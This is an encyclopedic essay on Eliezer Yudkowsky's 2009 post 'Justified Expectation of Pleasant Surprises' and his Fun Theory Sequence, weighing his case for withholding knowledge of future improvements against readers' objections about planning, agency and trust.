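# Yudkowsky's "Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises": should people in a good future know what is coming?

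## Fun Theory and Yudkowsky's picture of a good future

"Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises" is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 15 January 2009 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. He argues that people in a very good future should expect their lives to improve without knowing exactly how. Yudkowsky is an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence who at the time worked for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI smarter than humans. Later that year he spun the forum LessWrong off from Overcoming Bias, according to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*. The essay belongs to his Fun Theory Sequence, a series of posts from December 2008 and January 2009. "Fun Theory" is his name for the study of what makes a life worth living once scarcity, illness and drudgery are gone.

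### What the sequence was for

Yudkowsky started from George Orwell. In a 1943 essay for the weekly *Tribune*, published under the name John Freeman, Orwell praised Dickens as one of the very few modern authors who could portray happiness believably. He was critical of utopian writers. In a passage that LessWrong's *Fun Theory* reproduces, he wrote that the Christian Heaven as usually portrayed "would attract nobody", and that most Christian writers either declare it indescribable or offer gold, precious stones and endless hymns. Yudkowsky thought that if every picture of the future looks like a dreadful place to live, people lose the will to work towards any of them.

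Fun Theory also addresses boredom. Opponents of life-extension research and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) often object that a very long life would become tedious, and that minds made far more intelligent would exhaust every challenge known today. Yudkowsky wanted to find out whether the universe holds enough novelty and difficulty to prove them wrong. He also used the theory against religious explanations of evil, arguing that a benevolent designer would have improved the world along the lines Fun Theory describes, and that nobody has improved ours that way.

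His remaining aim was to argue that AI should be built with precisely chosen goals. Working through the details of a good life shows how many separate things go into it, such as learning, friendship, challenge and freedom, and a future that lacked almost any one of them could be very bad. An AI with goals picked at random would almost certainly produce a worthless galaxy.

Yudkowsky offered no experiments for most of this. His arguments rest on readers agreeing that, on reflection, they would want what he describes for themselves and for others. A reader who reflects and wants something else is therefore evidence against a particular claim, and the essay on pleasant surprises drew many such readers.

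On 26 January 2009 Yudkowsky condensed the series into *31 Laws of Fun*, a list of advice for authors and futurists. The first law is to picture a typical day in the life of someone who has lived in the good future for a while. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear "You'll never have to work again", but may find it much less fun two months later. The ninth law, which summarizes the essay on surprises, is that people should look forward to finding out what improvements the future holds, but should not know exactly what they are. Yudkowsky posted that essay between *Building Weirdtopia* (2009) and "Seduced by Imagination", in which he warned against pleasant hopes that are too specific.

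### Lives that keep getting better

The ninth law completes the eighth, which holds that any individual's life should get better and better over time. Yudkowsky had argued for the eighth law on 11 January in "Continuous Improvement", starting from evolution. Natural selection rarely favours a contented animal, because more food or more offspring would almost always be useful. Emotions steer an organism towards goals it has not yet reached but still can. Lasting happiness might therefore stay out of reach, however much the animal achieves. People get used to an improvement and its effect on their happiness fades, a pattern psychologists call the hedonic treadmill.

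The findings Yudkowsky cited partly support the idea of a hedonic treadmill. Lottery winners reported being about as happy as the average person a few months or years after winning. People with severed spinal cords had adjusted much better after six months than they had expected to, but they were still substantially less happy than the comparison groups, by about 0.75 standard deviations.

One response would be to remove the effect from the brain, at least for good events. Yudkowsky hesitated to endorse this because good events may get part of their quality from comparison with lesser ones, and because removing the effect came close to tampering with boredom, which he thought worth keeping. His usual rule was to change people's surroundings before altering their minds, so he asked whether their surroundings could improve fast enough to lift them to a new level of happiness before the last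 one grew stale.

His first answer was a joke, but the arithmetic was real. It assumed that an orgasm releases a microgram of signalling chemicals in the brain's pleasure centres, and that these are as dense as water. The quantity could then grow by a factor of about 10^47 before it collapsed into a black hole. At 10% growth a year, this would take t years, where 1.1^t = 10^47, so t = 47 / log₁₀(1.1), or about 1,135. Yudkowsky put it at less than 1,200 years.

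A redesigned brain could store pleasure as a number instead. The standard 64-bit floating-point format reaches about 10^308, which by the same calculation would last roughly 7,440 years before a bigger format was needed. One drawback is that the format keeps only about sixteen significant digits, so an ordinary human pleasure would eventually be lost to rounding. Another is that flipping a single bit could make a life 10^154 times happier.

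How long people's lives can keep improving depends on whether they need improvement by a percentage or by a fixed amount each year. Yudkowsky saw some reason to fear that they need a percentage, because Weber's law, a finding about perception, holds that the smallest difference people notice is a fixed fraction of what they already have. Suppose that value grows with the cube of brain size and people insist on 2% more value each year. The brain must then grow tenfold about every 350 years. Since the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms, growth would stop after about 28,000 years (80 × 350). If a fixed addition each year is enough, a mind could keep growing until the end of the universe under many cosmological theories.

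Yudkowsky was cautious about altering minds, but he made an exception for the tendency to drift back to an inherited level of happiness whatever happens. Some twin studies had suggested this tendency by attributing up to 80% of the variation in happiness to genes. If it meant that no change in surroundings could do much good, his advice was to "delete it without a qualm". The 80% figure doesn't show that changing people's surroundings can't help much, because it describes differences between people under present conditions and wouldn't change if everyone's happiness rose equally. One reader also wanted to keep their low natural level of happiness, believing it drove them to create.

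Other readers called the whole exercise premature optimisation, since nobody knows what a unit of pleasure is, let alone how a brain will represent one in the year 12,000. The reply in the comments was that people give up when they see nothing good ahead. That is a better defence of hoping for a good future than of the calculations. Still, if people do need steady proportional gains, each improvement must be larger than the last, so it is worth finding ways to get more enjoyment from each one. Yudkowsky proposes surprise as a way to do this.

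### A future that would shock us

A life that keeps improving for long enough will become something the person living it would not have recognised. In *Eutopia is Scary*, posted on 12 January 2009, Yudkowsky imagined Benjamin Franklin arriving in the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. The past seems just as strange to us, since sixteenth-century crowds watched a burning cat for entertainment. A future better than our present should likewise disturb us, precisely because it is better. Yudkowsky called such a future a "eutopia" and used "utopia" for the reassuring, dull kind.

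He did not think shock proved anything by itself, since most changes that would horrify us are bad. The Franklin comparison also assumes moral progress, and a reader of *31 Laws of Fun* asked how anyone knows there has been any. Perhaps Franklin would be horrified because parts of our world are horrifying. Another reader answered that his horror would concern either real evils, such as nuclear weapons, or old taboos that people have since dropped. Someone replied that the people who held those taboos probably counted them among their deepest values. Imagining Franklin's reaction cannot settle whether there has been moral progress.

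Franklin could not have foreseen the twenty-first century, but nobody hid it from him. Yudkowsky got the idea of deliberately withholding knowledge when he tried to write fiction about a better world in which he would feel out of place. He included any arguably good idea that offended him. One was to abolish textbooks and make it rude to discuss science in public, much as it is rude to tell someone on the way to a film whether the hero dies. To his surprise, he began to think this might be right.

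### Science as a secret

Later the same day he turned the idea into an exercise. In *Building Weirdtopia* he asked readers to describe a utopia, a dystopia and a "weirdtopia", a world that fits neither their hopes nor their fears but is still arguably better than the utopia. He filled in only one example himself. In the utopia everyone over nine understands evolution and Newtonian physics. In the weirdtopia people keep science secret so as not to spoil the surprises, and joint research involves frightening initiation rituals. Someone you meet may know only very basic science but will have personally made a revolutionary discovery in it, as you have, and the two of you cannot discuss what you found.

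Yudkowsky had argued for the idea almost a year earlier, on different grounds, in *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret* (2008). He claimed that people value what seems scarce, especially information, and assume that freely available knowledge cannot be important, so they ignore physics and join cults that guard their Great Truths. He suggested that people would come away satisfied if learning about natural selection cost $2,000 and involved torches, robes and a sacrificed ox. He was not seriously proposing to make science secret, at least for the moment, because efficiency still mattered, especially in medical research. That year he also wrote *The Failures of Eld Science*, a story in which students under a "sensei" puzzle over how the scientists of an earlier age could have been so slow.

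The first argument for secrecy is that it gets more people to study, and the second is that it preserves the pleasure of finding out. Commenters challenged the first. A reader in Britain pointed out that students there were leaving science for media studies, which is no more secret than physics. A working scientist objected that research depends on public criticism, so restricting access to knowledge would also damage the knowledge itself. The scientist's objection applies to the second argument too, but the point about media studies does not.

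It also needs an explanation of why finding out is pleasant. The twentieth law says that telling people truths they have not yet worked out for themselves does not always help them. Yudkowsky traced it to *Joy in Discovery* (2008), which considers why scientists take such intense pleasure in being the first to solve a problem. The kindest explanation is that they have worked on the problem from every side for months, so the answer makes everything fit together at once. A less flattering one is that people overvalue whatever took them effort. The least flattering is that they enjoy the status of beating everyone else.

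Yudkowsky's main conclusion in that essay is a reason against secrecy. In a large enough universe, someone already knows the answer to any question that has one, so the joy of discovery cannot sensibly depend on being first. If you don't know how your brain closes your hand into a fist, it is a mystery to you, whatever your neighbour knows. On this view, a library full of answers does no harm to someone who doesn't open the books. But about a week later he recommended secrecy, partly because people overvalue what is hard to get, a tendency he had just listed among the less charitable explanations.

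People may find it hard to leave the books shut, though. One reader of *Joy in Discovery* had stopped enjoying adventure games because the solutions were a click away. The reader got frustrated, looked up the answers, and lost the satisfaction of solving the puzzles. According to the seventeenth of the *31 Laws of Fun*, a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real even to people who refuse to take it. If that is right, self-control isn't enough to keep the challenge feeling real, and the answers have to be out of reach. This is the best support in the series for actually withholding answers, but it rests on introspection.

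Yudkowsky made a similar point to a reader called Doug, who had suggested under *Eutopia is Scary* that textbooks should work like walkthroughs, the step-by-step guides players consult when they get stuck in a game. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if he handed Doug a walkthrough of the rest of Doug's life. Doug said he would use it to get out of his current trouble with work and money, read some general advice, and then lock it in a bank deposit box for emergencies. He added that it might be worth searching it for a cure for cancer first. Yudkowsky had also put efficiency ahead of secrecy in medicine in 2008.

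### Keeping powerful minds off the field

In the weirdtopia, people keep secrets from one another. A mind far beyond theirs could arrange their ignorance much more thoroughly, but most of what Yudkowsky wrote about such minds gives reasons not to let it. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he examined the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, where people live for about four centuries in health and plenty under the care of vast artificial intelligences called Minds. He criticized the Culture because its citizens' futures hold nothing to be curious about. Anyone who wants something asks a Mind, which provides it and never tells the person to work it out alone.

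His larger complaint was that the Minds replace humans as the main characters. He compared them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who defeats the White Witch while the four children contribute little. He argued that human beings need to make their own destiny, which requires superior minds to stay out of the sphere in which humans act. The alternative is to change people's emotions so that they do not mind being overshadowed.

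This still leaves room for powerful AI. Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to have no subjective experience, if its builders could manage that, so that it would not be a new kind of person above everyone else. Humans could then grow more intelligent at a pace that suited them and decide later what other minds to create. The thirteenth law, from "Free to Optimize", is that the world should run on stable rules that are the same for everyone, with no higher power directing individual lives.

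A machine would break that law if it chose and scheduled each person's surprises, but it might not if it declined to answer certain questions. Judging by his criticism of the Minds, Yudkowsky would probably welcome some refusals. The distinction is hard to maintain, because a machine that knows which answers would change someone's life also shapes that life by withholding them.

Another difficulty, one reader argued, is that somebody among six billion people will want to become a Mind at once, and everyone else will be overshadowed again, this time by a former human. The AI could prevent this, but only by restricting one person's intelligence because others were not ready for it. Changing everyone else's emotions would also work, but Yudkowsky warns in his own twenty-third law that tampering with minds is far more fraught than changing their surroundings.

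## Yudkowsky's case for not knowing what is coming

Yudkowsky opened the essay with a computer game he had recently tried. From the first minute of play, a status screen showed every ability his character could ever acquire, greyed out but fully described. Players call such a chart a skill tree. He strongly suspected that showing it from the start was a serious mistake about fun, though he noted that he was not a game designer. The game also offered a great many choices and charged points for each, so every purchase felt like a loss, but he set those faults aside to concentrate on the display.

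### What the game got wrong

He had three complaints. All the good news came at once, when each item would have had more effect by itself. He had to wait a long time before he could use any of it. While he waited, he kept comparing the weak character he was playing with the powerful one on the screen.

The complaints rested on a general claim about gifts. Hearing about a gift in advance is pleasant, but less so than it might be, because you don't have it yet. Getting it later is pleasant too, if the wait hasn't been too long. Yudkowsky expected that getting it without warning would give a stronger moment of pleasure, though he admitted he couldn't think of a good experimental result to support this.

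The complaint about the package is the easiest to make precise. Suppose the pleasure of good news grows as the square root of what the news is worth, so that news worth four times as much gives only twice the pleasure. A player who learns of ten abilities worth 100 each on ten separate occasions gets √100 = 10 units of pleasure each time, or 100 in all. A player who learns of all ten at once gets √1,000, or about 32, because the news is worth 1,000 in total. The square root is only an example, but separate announcements give more total pleasure under any curve that keeps flattening as the news gets bigger. If pleasure were proportional to worth, splitting up the news would make no difference.

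This is a reason to spread the news out, not to keep each ability unknown until it arrives. The designers could have revealed one new ability at every level, long before the player could buy it, and still earned the full 100. The same arithmetic even counts against surprise. If a gift worth 100 delivers half its value as news and half on arrival, someone who hears about it beforehand gets two pleasures of √50, about 14 in total, while someone who gets it without warning has one pleasure of √100, or 10. To prefer the surprise, Yudkowsky must also assume either that the news and the gift strengthen each other when they come together, or that the wait between them takes away more than the extra four units.

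So the case for silence depends mostly on the wait and the comparison. The comparison also gets worse as the improvements get larger. Yudkowsky wanted lives to keep getting better for a very long time, and anyone's present self would look feeble next to a complete list of the abilities to come. He had to assume that a gap hurts more when people can see it in detail than when they merely know about it, because people in his ideal future also know that they will be much better off later.

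### Two worlds

Yudkowsky then moved from games to whole lives, describing two worlds, both full of challenge and novelty, in which people get smarter and gain abilities as they age. In the open world, everyone talks about the abilities that come with seniority, so the young know what they have to look forward to. In the secretive world, older people refuse to discuss certain aspects of growing up, and the young have to wait to find out. He asked readers which world they would prefer and how much they would want to live in the secretive one. The secretive world seemed "more alive" to him, and imagining life there gave him a stronger will to live, because he would have to stay alive to find out what happened next.

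People don't always prefer the life they most want to continue. A viewer may keep watching a mediocre series because every episode ends on a cliffhanger, yet be content when a better one finishes. So a reader who shares Yudkowsky's reaction has learned that curiosity is a strong motive for going on, but not that people are happier in the secretive world. Curiosity still matters to Fun Theory, which had to answer the objection that very long lives would become tedious. Someone aged 300 who doesn't know what people can do at 400 has a reason to live that long.

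The thought experiment avoids one complication of the game. People gain the abilities with age and don't have to choose between them, so ignorance can't lead to a bad choice. Planning, which many readers thought Yudkowsky's account left out, hardly matters here.

The comparison is less clean in another respect, because somebody in the secretive world always knows what is coming. People in the eighteenth century could not have told their children about antibiotics, but the older people in this world could say what they know and choose not to. A person might enjoy a future that nobody can foresee and still resent neighbours who can foresee it and won't say. Yudkowsky offered no third world in which nobody knows, so readers who choose the open world may be rejecting the secrecy rather than the surprise.

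### Vague hope

Staying alive to see what happens next is a kind of hope, and Yudkowsky went on to discuss hope in general, without claiming that his points were original. He remembered times when he had believed that things would improve soon enough to look forward to, and times when he had believed it less, and he had trouble describing how much difference it made. He had also met people whom life seemed to have crushed. He wrote that going without hope for long enough destroys someone's will to live, even without a catastrophe.

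Yudkowsky thought existential angst might come from a serious problem that a person never thinks about explicitly, so the pain seems a natural and permanent part of life. To find the problem, he would first ask whether the person expected their life to improve in the near or medium term. In *31 Laws of Fun* he applied the same diagnosis to fiction, arguing that if a utopia stays gloomy however much its author tries to brighten it, the author is ignoring at least one major problem.

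Yudkowsky bases all this on his memory and on people he had met. Hope is also hard to separate from its causes, since people who expect no improvement often have lives that are going badly, and their circumstances may explain much of their misery.

Yudkowsky thought people underrated vague hope, a well-founded belief that life will get better, held without knowing what the particular improvements will be. People know less about the future than about the past, so an honest forecast should be vaguer than an honest history. Yudkowsky was still suspicious of vagueness, as were many readers of his blog about errors in reasoning. For them "vague" is usually a criticism, which suggests a herbal remedy whose benefits nobody can observe or a prophecy worded so that no event could refute it.

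Yudkowsky thought good evidence could support a hope with few details. He rejected detailed hopes that had only vague reasons behind them. A lottery ticket offers a specific hope, a fortune on a known date, at terrible odds. He disapproved of buying tickets, but thought he understood why people did.

The argument supports beliefs that are exactly as vague as the evidence, so it gives no reason to keep a belief vague once better evidence is available, whether from a library or an older neighbour. Here Yudkowsky relied on a hope that we would go on knowing little about the future for as long as human emotions stay as they are. That hope depends on his earlier claims about pleasure and the will to live, which he supported only with introspection.

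Yudkowsky thinks the best ground for vague hope is experience of a life in which pleasant surprises come often but irregularly. If the past ten years brought you five good things you hadn't seen coming, you can reasonably expect more without being able to name one. He joked that anyone to whom this wasn't happening should file a bug report with the authorities. But the people who most need hope have the least of this evidence. One reader of his next essay argued instead from history that because life has improved over time, it will probably go on improving in ways nobody can specify. People with bad luck can use that argument too, but the reader conceded that it applies to people on average and guarantees nothing for any particular person.

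### A walkthrough of your life

Yudkowsky put "a walkthrough for the game" near the top of his list of poisoned gifts that a powerful mind could give a weaker one. Walkthroughs had come up a few days earlier in his exchange with Doug under *Eutopia is Scary*, where he added the condition that Doug should look only when stuck. He granted that he and Doug might both be the wrong people to ask, but he didn't think people in eutopia used walkthroughs.

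Doug would not use the book to look up winning lottery numbers or stock market returns, because that would be cheating, and he wanted to avoid blunders rather than have every puzzle solved for him. Other comments described milder guides. One reader had once written a game guide with only general strategies, things to avoid and warnings about what to be ready for, and saw no harm in having something similar for life. Another possible guide would list only the things a player can permanently miss.

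The essay keeps none of these distinctions, and its walkthrough is complete and comes from a "big mind". A complete walkthrough would also do more harm than the screen that had annoyed Yudkowsky. The screen showed him the rewards, but he still had to earn them. A walkthrough also gives the solutions, so it removes the challenge as well as the surprise. In *31 Laws of Fun* he wanted people to still need to "imagine, plan and navigate their own futures", which they would not need to do if they followed instructions to the end. But planning requires some idea of what lies ahead, so this principle also counts against complete ignorance. Doug's limited use of the book fits the principle better than a complete walkthrough or no information at all.

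### Can anyone expect a pleasant surprise?

The essay's title sounds contradictory, since an event you justifiably expect isn't much of a surprise. Yudkowsky answered in an aside that you can expect a surprise if you aren't "logically omniscient", that is, if you don't already know everything that follows from your beliefs. This answer needs more argument, because a result he had explained himself seems to rule out pleasant surprises, at least on average.

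He had explained it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, posted in August 2007. His example came from Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described the reasoning used against women accused of witchcraft. If the accused had led a bad life, that proved her guilt. If she had led a good one, that proved it too, because witches try to appear virtuous. Evidence cannot work like this. Let H be a claim and E an observation you may or may not make. Then

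P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Here P(H) is your present confidence in the claim, and P(H|E) is your confidence after observing E. Your present confidence must equal the average of your possible later confidences, weighted by how likely each one is, so a likely small rise must be balanced by an unlikely large fall. Suppose you are 80% sure that your next decade will be better than the last, and you think there is a 90% chance of good news this year that would raise your confidence to 85%. If the news doesn't come, your confidence must fall to 35%, because 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%.

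In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga discussed a related principle about trusting your future self. Roughly, you should believe now what you expect to believe later, allowing for information you will have lost by then. If you are sure that next year you will rate your life more highly than you now predict, you should raise your prediction today.

The rule applies to amounts as well as probabilities. A LessWrong reference entry, also titled *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, lists the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations as other names for it. If a gift is equally likely to be worth 6 or 14, its expected worth is 10. The prediction error, which is how good the outcome is minus how good you expected it to be, will be +4 half the time and −4, a disappointment, the other half. Disappointments can be made rarer, but then they must be larger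 than the pleasant surprises. If the gift is worth 11 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise, you still expect 10, and one disappointment of 9 cancels nine pleasant surprises of 1.

Someone who always expects 5 and always gets 10 will be delighted every time, but only because they fail to learn. Each surprise is a reason to expect more next time, and once they expect 10, getting 10 no longer surprises them. If a pleasant surprise means an outcome better than you expected, this is awkward for Yudkowsky, who named past surprises as the best reason to expect future ones.

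The title makes sense if the surprise concerns which good thing happens. Suppose you know that one of ten gifts will arrive, each equally likely and each worth exactly 10 to you. You know how good the gift will be, but you can still be surprised by which one arrives, because you gave each only one chance in ten. You can therefore be certain that something you thought unlikely will happen and that you will like it. This reading also fits Yudkowsky's ninth law. The surprise doesn't depend on limited reasoning ability, since a perfect reasoner who lacked the relevant facts couldn't name the gift either.

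Yudkowsky had described a similar combination in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), using chess, which he played about twice a year. If he played the former world champion Garry Kasparov, he could not predict each move, or he would be at least as good himself, but he could predict that he would lose. He also imagined a computer that chose its moves at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's moves. His forecast of the next move would be the same for both opponents, yet he would easily beat the computer, because its strange moves would probably be blunders, while a strange move by Kasparov would probably mean that Yudkowsky had missed something.

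You can expect an unforeseen event to be good only if you have reason to trust whatever produces it. People in a good future would be like spectators who have bet on Kasparov and are confident that he will win, though they cannot predict his next move.

Defending the title this way weakens the argument from pleasure. If people enjoy a surprise because it is better than they expected, they won't get that pleasure from a mystery gift that is exactly as good as they expected. Any pleasure the mystery adds would have to come from the gift being new or from satisfying their curiosity, and experiments would be needed to show whether it does.

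Irregular timing may recover part of the loss. If a gift worth 10 has a 1% chance of arriving on any given day, you should expect 0.1 a day. Most days fall short of that by 0.1, and the day the gift arrives exceeds it by 9.9. These errors still average zero, but people's feelings about them may not, because hardly anyone is sad that a gift didn't arrive on a particular day, while almost anyone would notice when it did.

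### "Seduced by Imagination"

On 16 January, the day after the essay, Yudkowsky posted a warning about imagined futures. He had first noticed the danger in his own fiction. The world he described in *Eutopia is Scary* became so attractive that he had to make a serious effort not to lose himself in it. He hadn't seen this happen with Banks's Culture or with the Golden Oecumene, the future society in John C. Wright's novels. He suspected the danger was greater when a world suited one person too well.

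In "Seduced by Imagination", Yudkowsky advised readers not to dwell much on pleasant futures, because they can't live in them and the daydreams drain emotional energy from the lives they do have. The danger is greatest just after a blow, when people most need hope but the real world hurts most and the imagined one is most tempting. A summary reposted by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Seduced by Imagination* adds that detailed scenarios make people forget how much they don't know. Yudkowsky recommended comparing the present with the past instead, to see how far humanity has come. One reader already did this, and was glad not to be a subsistence farmer facing starvation after a bad harvest.

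The harm resembles what Yudkowsky had disliked in the game, where a weak present was compared with a splendid future. But keeping the real list secret would not protect people from it, since they can invent the details themselves.

The warning also limits what Fun Theory can do. Yudkowsky had worried about dull utopias from the start, but now he also feared that vivid ones would use up the energy people needed to build a better future. He wanted only enough theory to justify hope, so he asked readers whether the abstract principles were enough to make them look forward to the future. One reader said yes, but another found the principles too abstract to have much emotional appeal. That reader suggested starting with cruder pleasures, such as a "monkey with a million bananas", and then reasoning that a future built on Fun Theory would be even better.

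A third reader recognized the danger, having grown up absorbed in books, films and games whose characters came to feel more real than people. Other people had invented those worlds for a general audience, which suggests that a world can have this effect without being specially suited to one person.

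## The case for knowing in advance

Many commenters on the essay preferred the open world, where everyone discusses the abilities that come with age. Those who made games discussed the status screen first, because they thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood its purpose.

### Choices that can't be undone

Yudkowsky discussed whether a game should show players its later abilities, leaving aside what they must spend to get them. Game designers replied that players need to see the abilities in advance because they have to spend points on them. In many games, players can't get back the points they spend on one ability, so those who can't see the later ones often regret their choices.

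One developer gave the example of a player who chooses between abilities A and B early in the game and between C and D later, where A works especially well with C. Suppose each ability is worth 10 and the pairing adds another 10. Players who can see all four abilities take A and then C, for a total of 30. Players who see only A and B at first will pick B half the time and finish with 20, so their average is 25. The surprise of discovering C would have to be worth more than 5 to make up for the difference. The odds of finding the best path get worse as the number of choices grows. With ten such choices in a row and only one best path, a player who can't see ahead has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

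Another critic compared the hidden tree to attending college without being allowed to see the graduation requirements. Students could see only this semester's classes and perhaps next semester's, and if they chose badly, they could delete their credits and start again.

Yudkowsky agreed that a designer couldn't simply remove the information from a game like this. He called the display "poor game design compensating for poor game design". If a game offers only one way to succeed and players can't reverse their choices, its designer has to tell them too much about the future. A better game would resemble real life and offer several routes to a goal. In the developer's example, if B and D together were as good as A and C, the blind player would lose nothing.

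The critic replied that few designers, even professionals, are that good. Players of an excellent game might not need advance knowledge, but in most games it lets them plan around the designer's mistakes. The critic added that players have only the information in the game, while people in real life can learn from many examples. This makes the secretive world look worse, because older people there remove some of those examples by refusing to talk.

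Other readers suggested letting players easily reverse their choices, which would allow both discovery and planning. This works well for points in a game but less well for a life, because someone who spends ten years on the wrong training can't get those years back.

Planning can matter even when people don't choose which abilities they gain, as in Yudkowsky's two worlds. One reader imagined spending a fortune on a fire-protection amulet for fighting dragons, and then gaining a skill for avoiding dragon breath. In the world where future abilities are kept secret, someone might spend their thirties working hard to learn what everyone gains at fifty.

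One reader thought that players who knew more would agonize more over their choices. The critic who had described the college answered that ignorance only postpones the pain. A player who learns at level 10 that flying required two points in agility by level 6 feels the whole loss at once, then goes online to see what else the developers hid.

A game designer also challenged the assumption that a gap hurts more when people can see it in detail. Teenagers who can't yet drive imagine how wonderful it must be, while adults know about errands and traffic. Similarly, players who know only that they missed some abilities can regret anything they can imagine, including things the game never offered, while players who know which ones they missed can regret only those. Yudkowsky and the designer both relied on their own experience, so the question remains open.

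Some players enjoy the planning more than the abilities. One reader pointed to *Magic: The Gathering*, a card game in which players build their own decks before they meet. They can study every available card while building, but the game is still full of surprises because they can't predict which cards they will draw.

### Who is in control

Many readers disliked the secretive world for reasons unrelated to bad choices. One wrote, about fifteen years after the essay appeared, that being unable to learn what others know about your future feels like "not having agency". Another wanted to kick everyone in that world. A third called the pleasure of discovering things withheld on purpose "ersatz fun", because life already contains plenty that people have to discover for themselves.

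These complaints are about concealment, so they don't apply to a future that nobody can foresee. A few readers objected to both, and one thought it would be even worse for nobody to be in control than for someone else to be.

The essay relies on two kinds of ignorance. Yudkowsky defends vague hope about a future that nobody knows, but in his game and his secretive world, some people know what is coming and others don't. A reader can accept his defence of vague hope and still want the older neighbours to share what they know.

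The two kinds may be hard to keep apart in the future Yudkowsky had in mind. If a "big mind" could write a walkthrough of a person's life, it would know much of what people didn't, and many of their remaining surprises would be things it had chosen not to tell them.

Yudkowsky had already written about control in *Free to Optimize*, the source of his law that the world should run on stable rules. He began with the legal principle that courts should follow precedent. He had thought this was just reverence for the past, and was surprised to learn that it is meant to make the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and make plans knowing the legal consequences. He wanted people in a good future to be able to use its rules in the same way. He wrote that to live by your own strength, you must be able to "grasp some of the relation between [your] actions and their consequences".

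This requires that what happens to you depends on what you do, and that you have some idea how. Yudkowsky examined the first condition with an example in which an AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 by your own efforts, and gives you $250 to make sure you have at least $1,000,000. On one view you earned 99.975% of the money yourself, but on another your work made no difference, because the AI would have given you the whole million if it had predicted you would earn nothing. An AI that gave you $1,000,000 regardless of what you earned would help you much more but interfere less, since every dollar you earned would add to the total.

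A reader of the essay on surprises proposed a game that rewards players with an unexpected ability that suits their character perfectly, however they have developed it. This has the same problem as the AI with its $250. A developer objected that players would soon realize they would get something suitable whatever they chose, and most of the pleasure would disappear. Both agreed that the trick might work once or a few times. So a world can be designed so that its surprises are guaranteed to be pleasant, but if the design corrects for whatever people choose, their choices matter less.

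Withholding information damages the other requirement, because people can't see where their choices lead. If you choose between two unlabelled doors, your choice decides what you get, but you can't aim for a particular result. In November 2011 a reader used *Free to Optimize* to make this objection to the essay on surprises, arguing that players aren't free to optimize unless they know which skills are available.

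Yudkowsky's partial defence is that knowing the rules is different from knowing what will happen. Chess players know every rule and still can't foresee the game. Replying to comments on *Free to Optimize*, he wrote that humans must be able to understand the rules, even if they can't understand the process that produced them. He also thought one person should be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night, but he didn't ask for people's lives to be predictable.

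But a skill tree is closer to a rule than to an event, since it shows what each point unlocks and what that leads to. Abilities that everyone gains at a certain age are also a regular feature of the world. By the standard of *Free to Optimize*, people should be able to look up both, and their surprises should come from what they and others do with them.

Yudkowsky also can't settle the matter by showing that people would be happier in the secretive world. In a comment on *Free to Optimize*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked him whether two people could have identical brain states and yet be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky said they could, because he was using "Fun" to mean a good life, and it mattered to him whether the person you love is real or a puppet, even if you can't tell. He also thought people could want to steer their own lives and not just believe that they do. So on his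 own theory, a surprise could give more pleasure than advance knowledge and still be worse for someone who wants to be in control.

### Whether silence can be trusted

One reader doubted that anyone could justifiably expect a surprise to be pleasant if other people were hiding it. Most people enjoy sharing good news, so when they keep quiet, the news is more likely to be bad. Suppose 80 of every 100 things ahead of you are good, and the people who know about them keep quiet about a tenth of the good things and half of the bad ones. They are then hiding 8 good things and 10 bad ones, so if they won't talk about something, your confidence that it is good should fall from 80% to 44%. The reader expected this to cause anxiety beforehand and resentment afterwards, which could outweigh the pleasure of the surprise.

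Another reader replied that people often trust those who hide things from them. If a good novelist leaves you wondering who committed the murder, you can be fairly sure that you will find out and enjoy it. A third reader said that viewers similarly use the first few minutes of a film to judge whether the film-makers are competent enough to trust with the next two hours.

Novelists hide good and bad developments alike, so their silence isn't evidence of either. A custom of never discussing certain ages could have the same effect if everybody followed it. But readers also trust a novelist because of earlier books, and misplaced trust does them little harm because they can stop reading.

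The people who hide what is coming may also want something other than your enjoyment. One reader suspected that game companies care more about how long people play than about how much fun they have, and gave *World of Warcraft* and *FarmVille* as examples. Such a company could use players' curiosity to keep them playing after they stop enjoying the game.

A custom of complete silence would also be dangerous. One reader wanted to be told about sexually transmitted diseases before a first date, and about serial killers before meeting one. Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that he was discussing good news. If older people always warned of dangers and kept quiet only about pleasures, nobody would face a danger unprepared. Their silence would also become reassuring, because anything they left unsaid would be good.

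That is much better than the secretive world, but people would have to agree on what counts as a danger. Yudkowsky expected a good future to shock anyone who arrived from a worse one. A change that delights a person of 400 might horrify a person of 40, who would want to hear about it in time to avoid it.

### Readers who like spoilers

Some readers don't enjoy surprises. One liked chain restaurants because they offer none, and said the chains' success suggests many people agree. Another was baffled when they first heard the word "spoiler", and thought only a poor story could be ruined by knowing its ending. A third enjoyed reading walkthroughs more than playing the games. The reader who had written of "ersatz fun" came back fifteen years later to say they would rather read a film's plot on Wikipedia than watch the film, then found they had expressed the same attitude in 2009.

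Others enjoyed looking forward to what they knew was coming. One reader argued that a player one level away from a skill they know is splendid has a better reason to continue than a player one level away from something that may be useless. Another imagined a world in which people learn each morning what wonderful gift they will receive before bed, so that they have the pleasure of anticipation every day but never wait longer than a day for the gift.

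Yudkowsky worried about much longer waits, and one reader's experience supports him. The reader quit *World of Warcraft* because thinking about future pleasures left them unable to appreciate the current ones. They could spend hours working out how to get a pony by level 53, and would then spend 52 levels wanting it. They felt they ought to prefer choosing with full knowledge, but they had usually had more fun in games where they occasionally found out too late that they could have had a pony.

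People who ask for information may not always enjoy having it. One player's comment can't show how common this is, but it weakens any argument based only on which world readers say they would choose.

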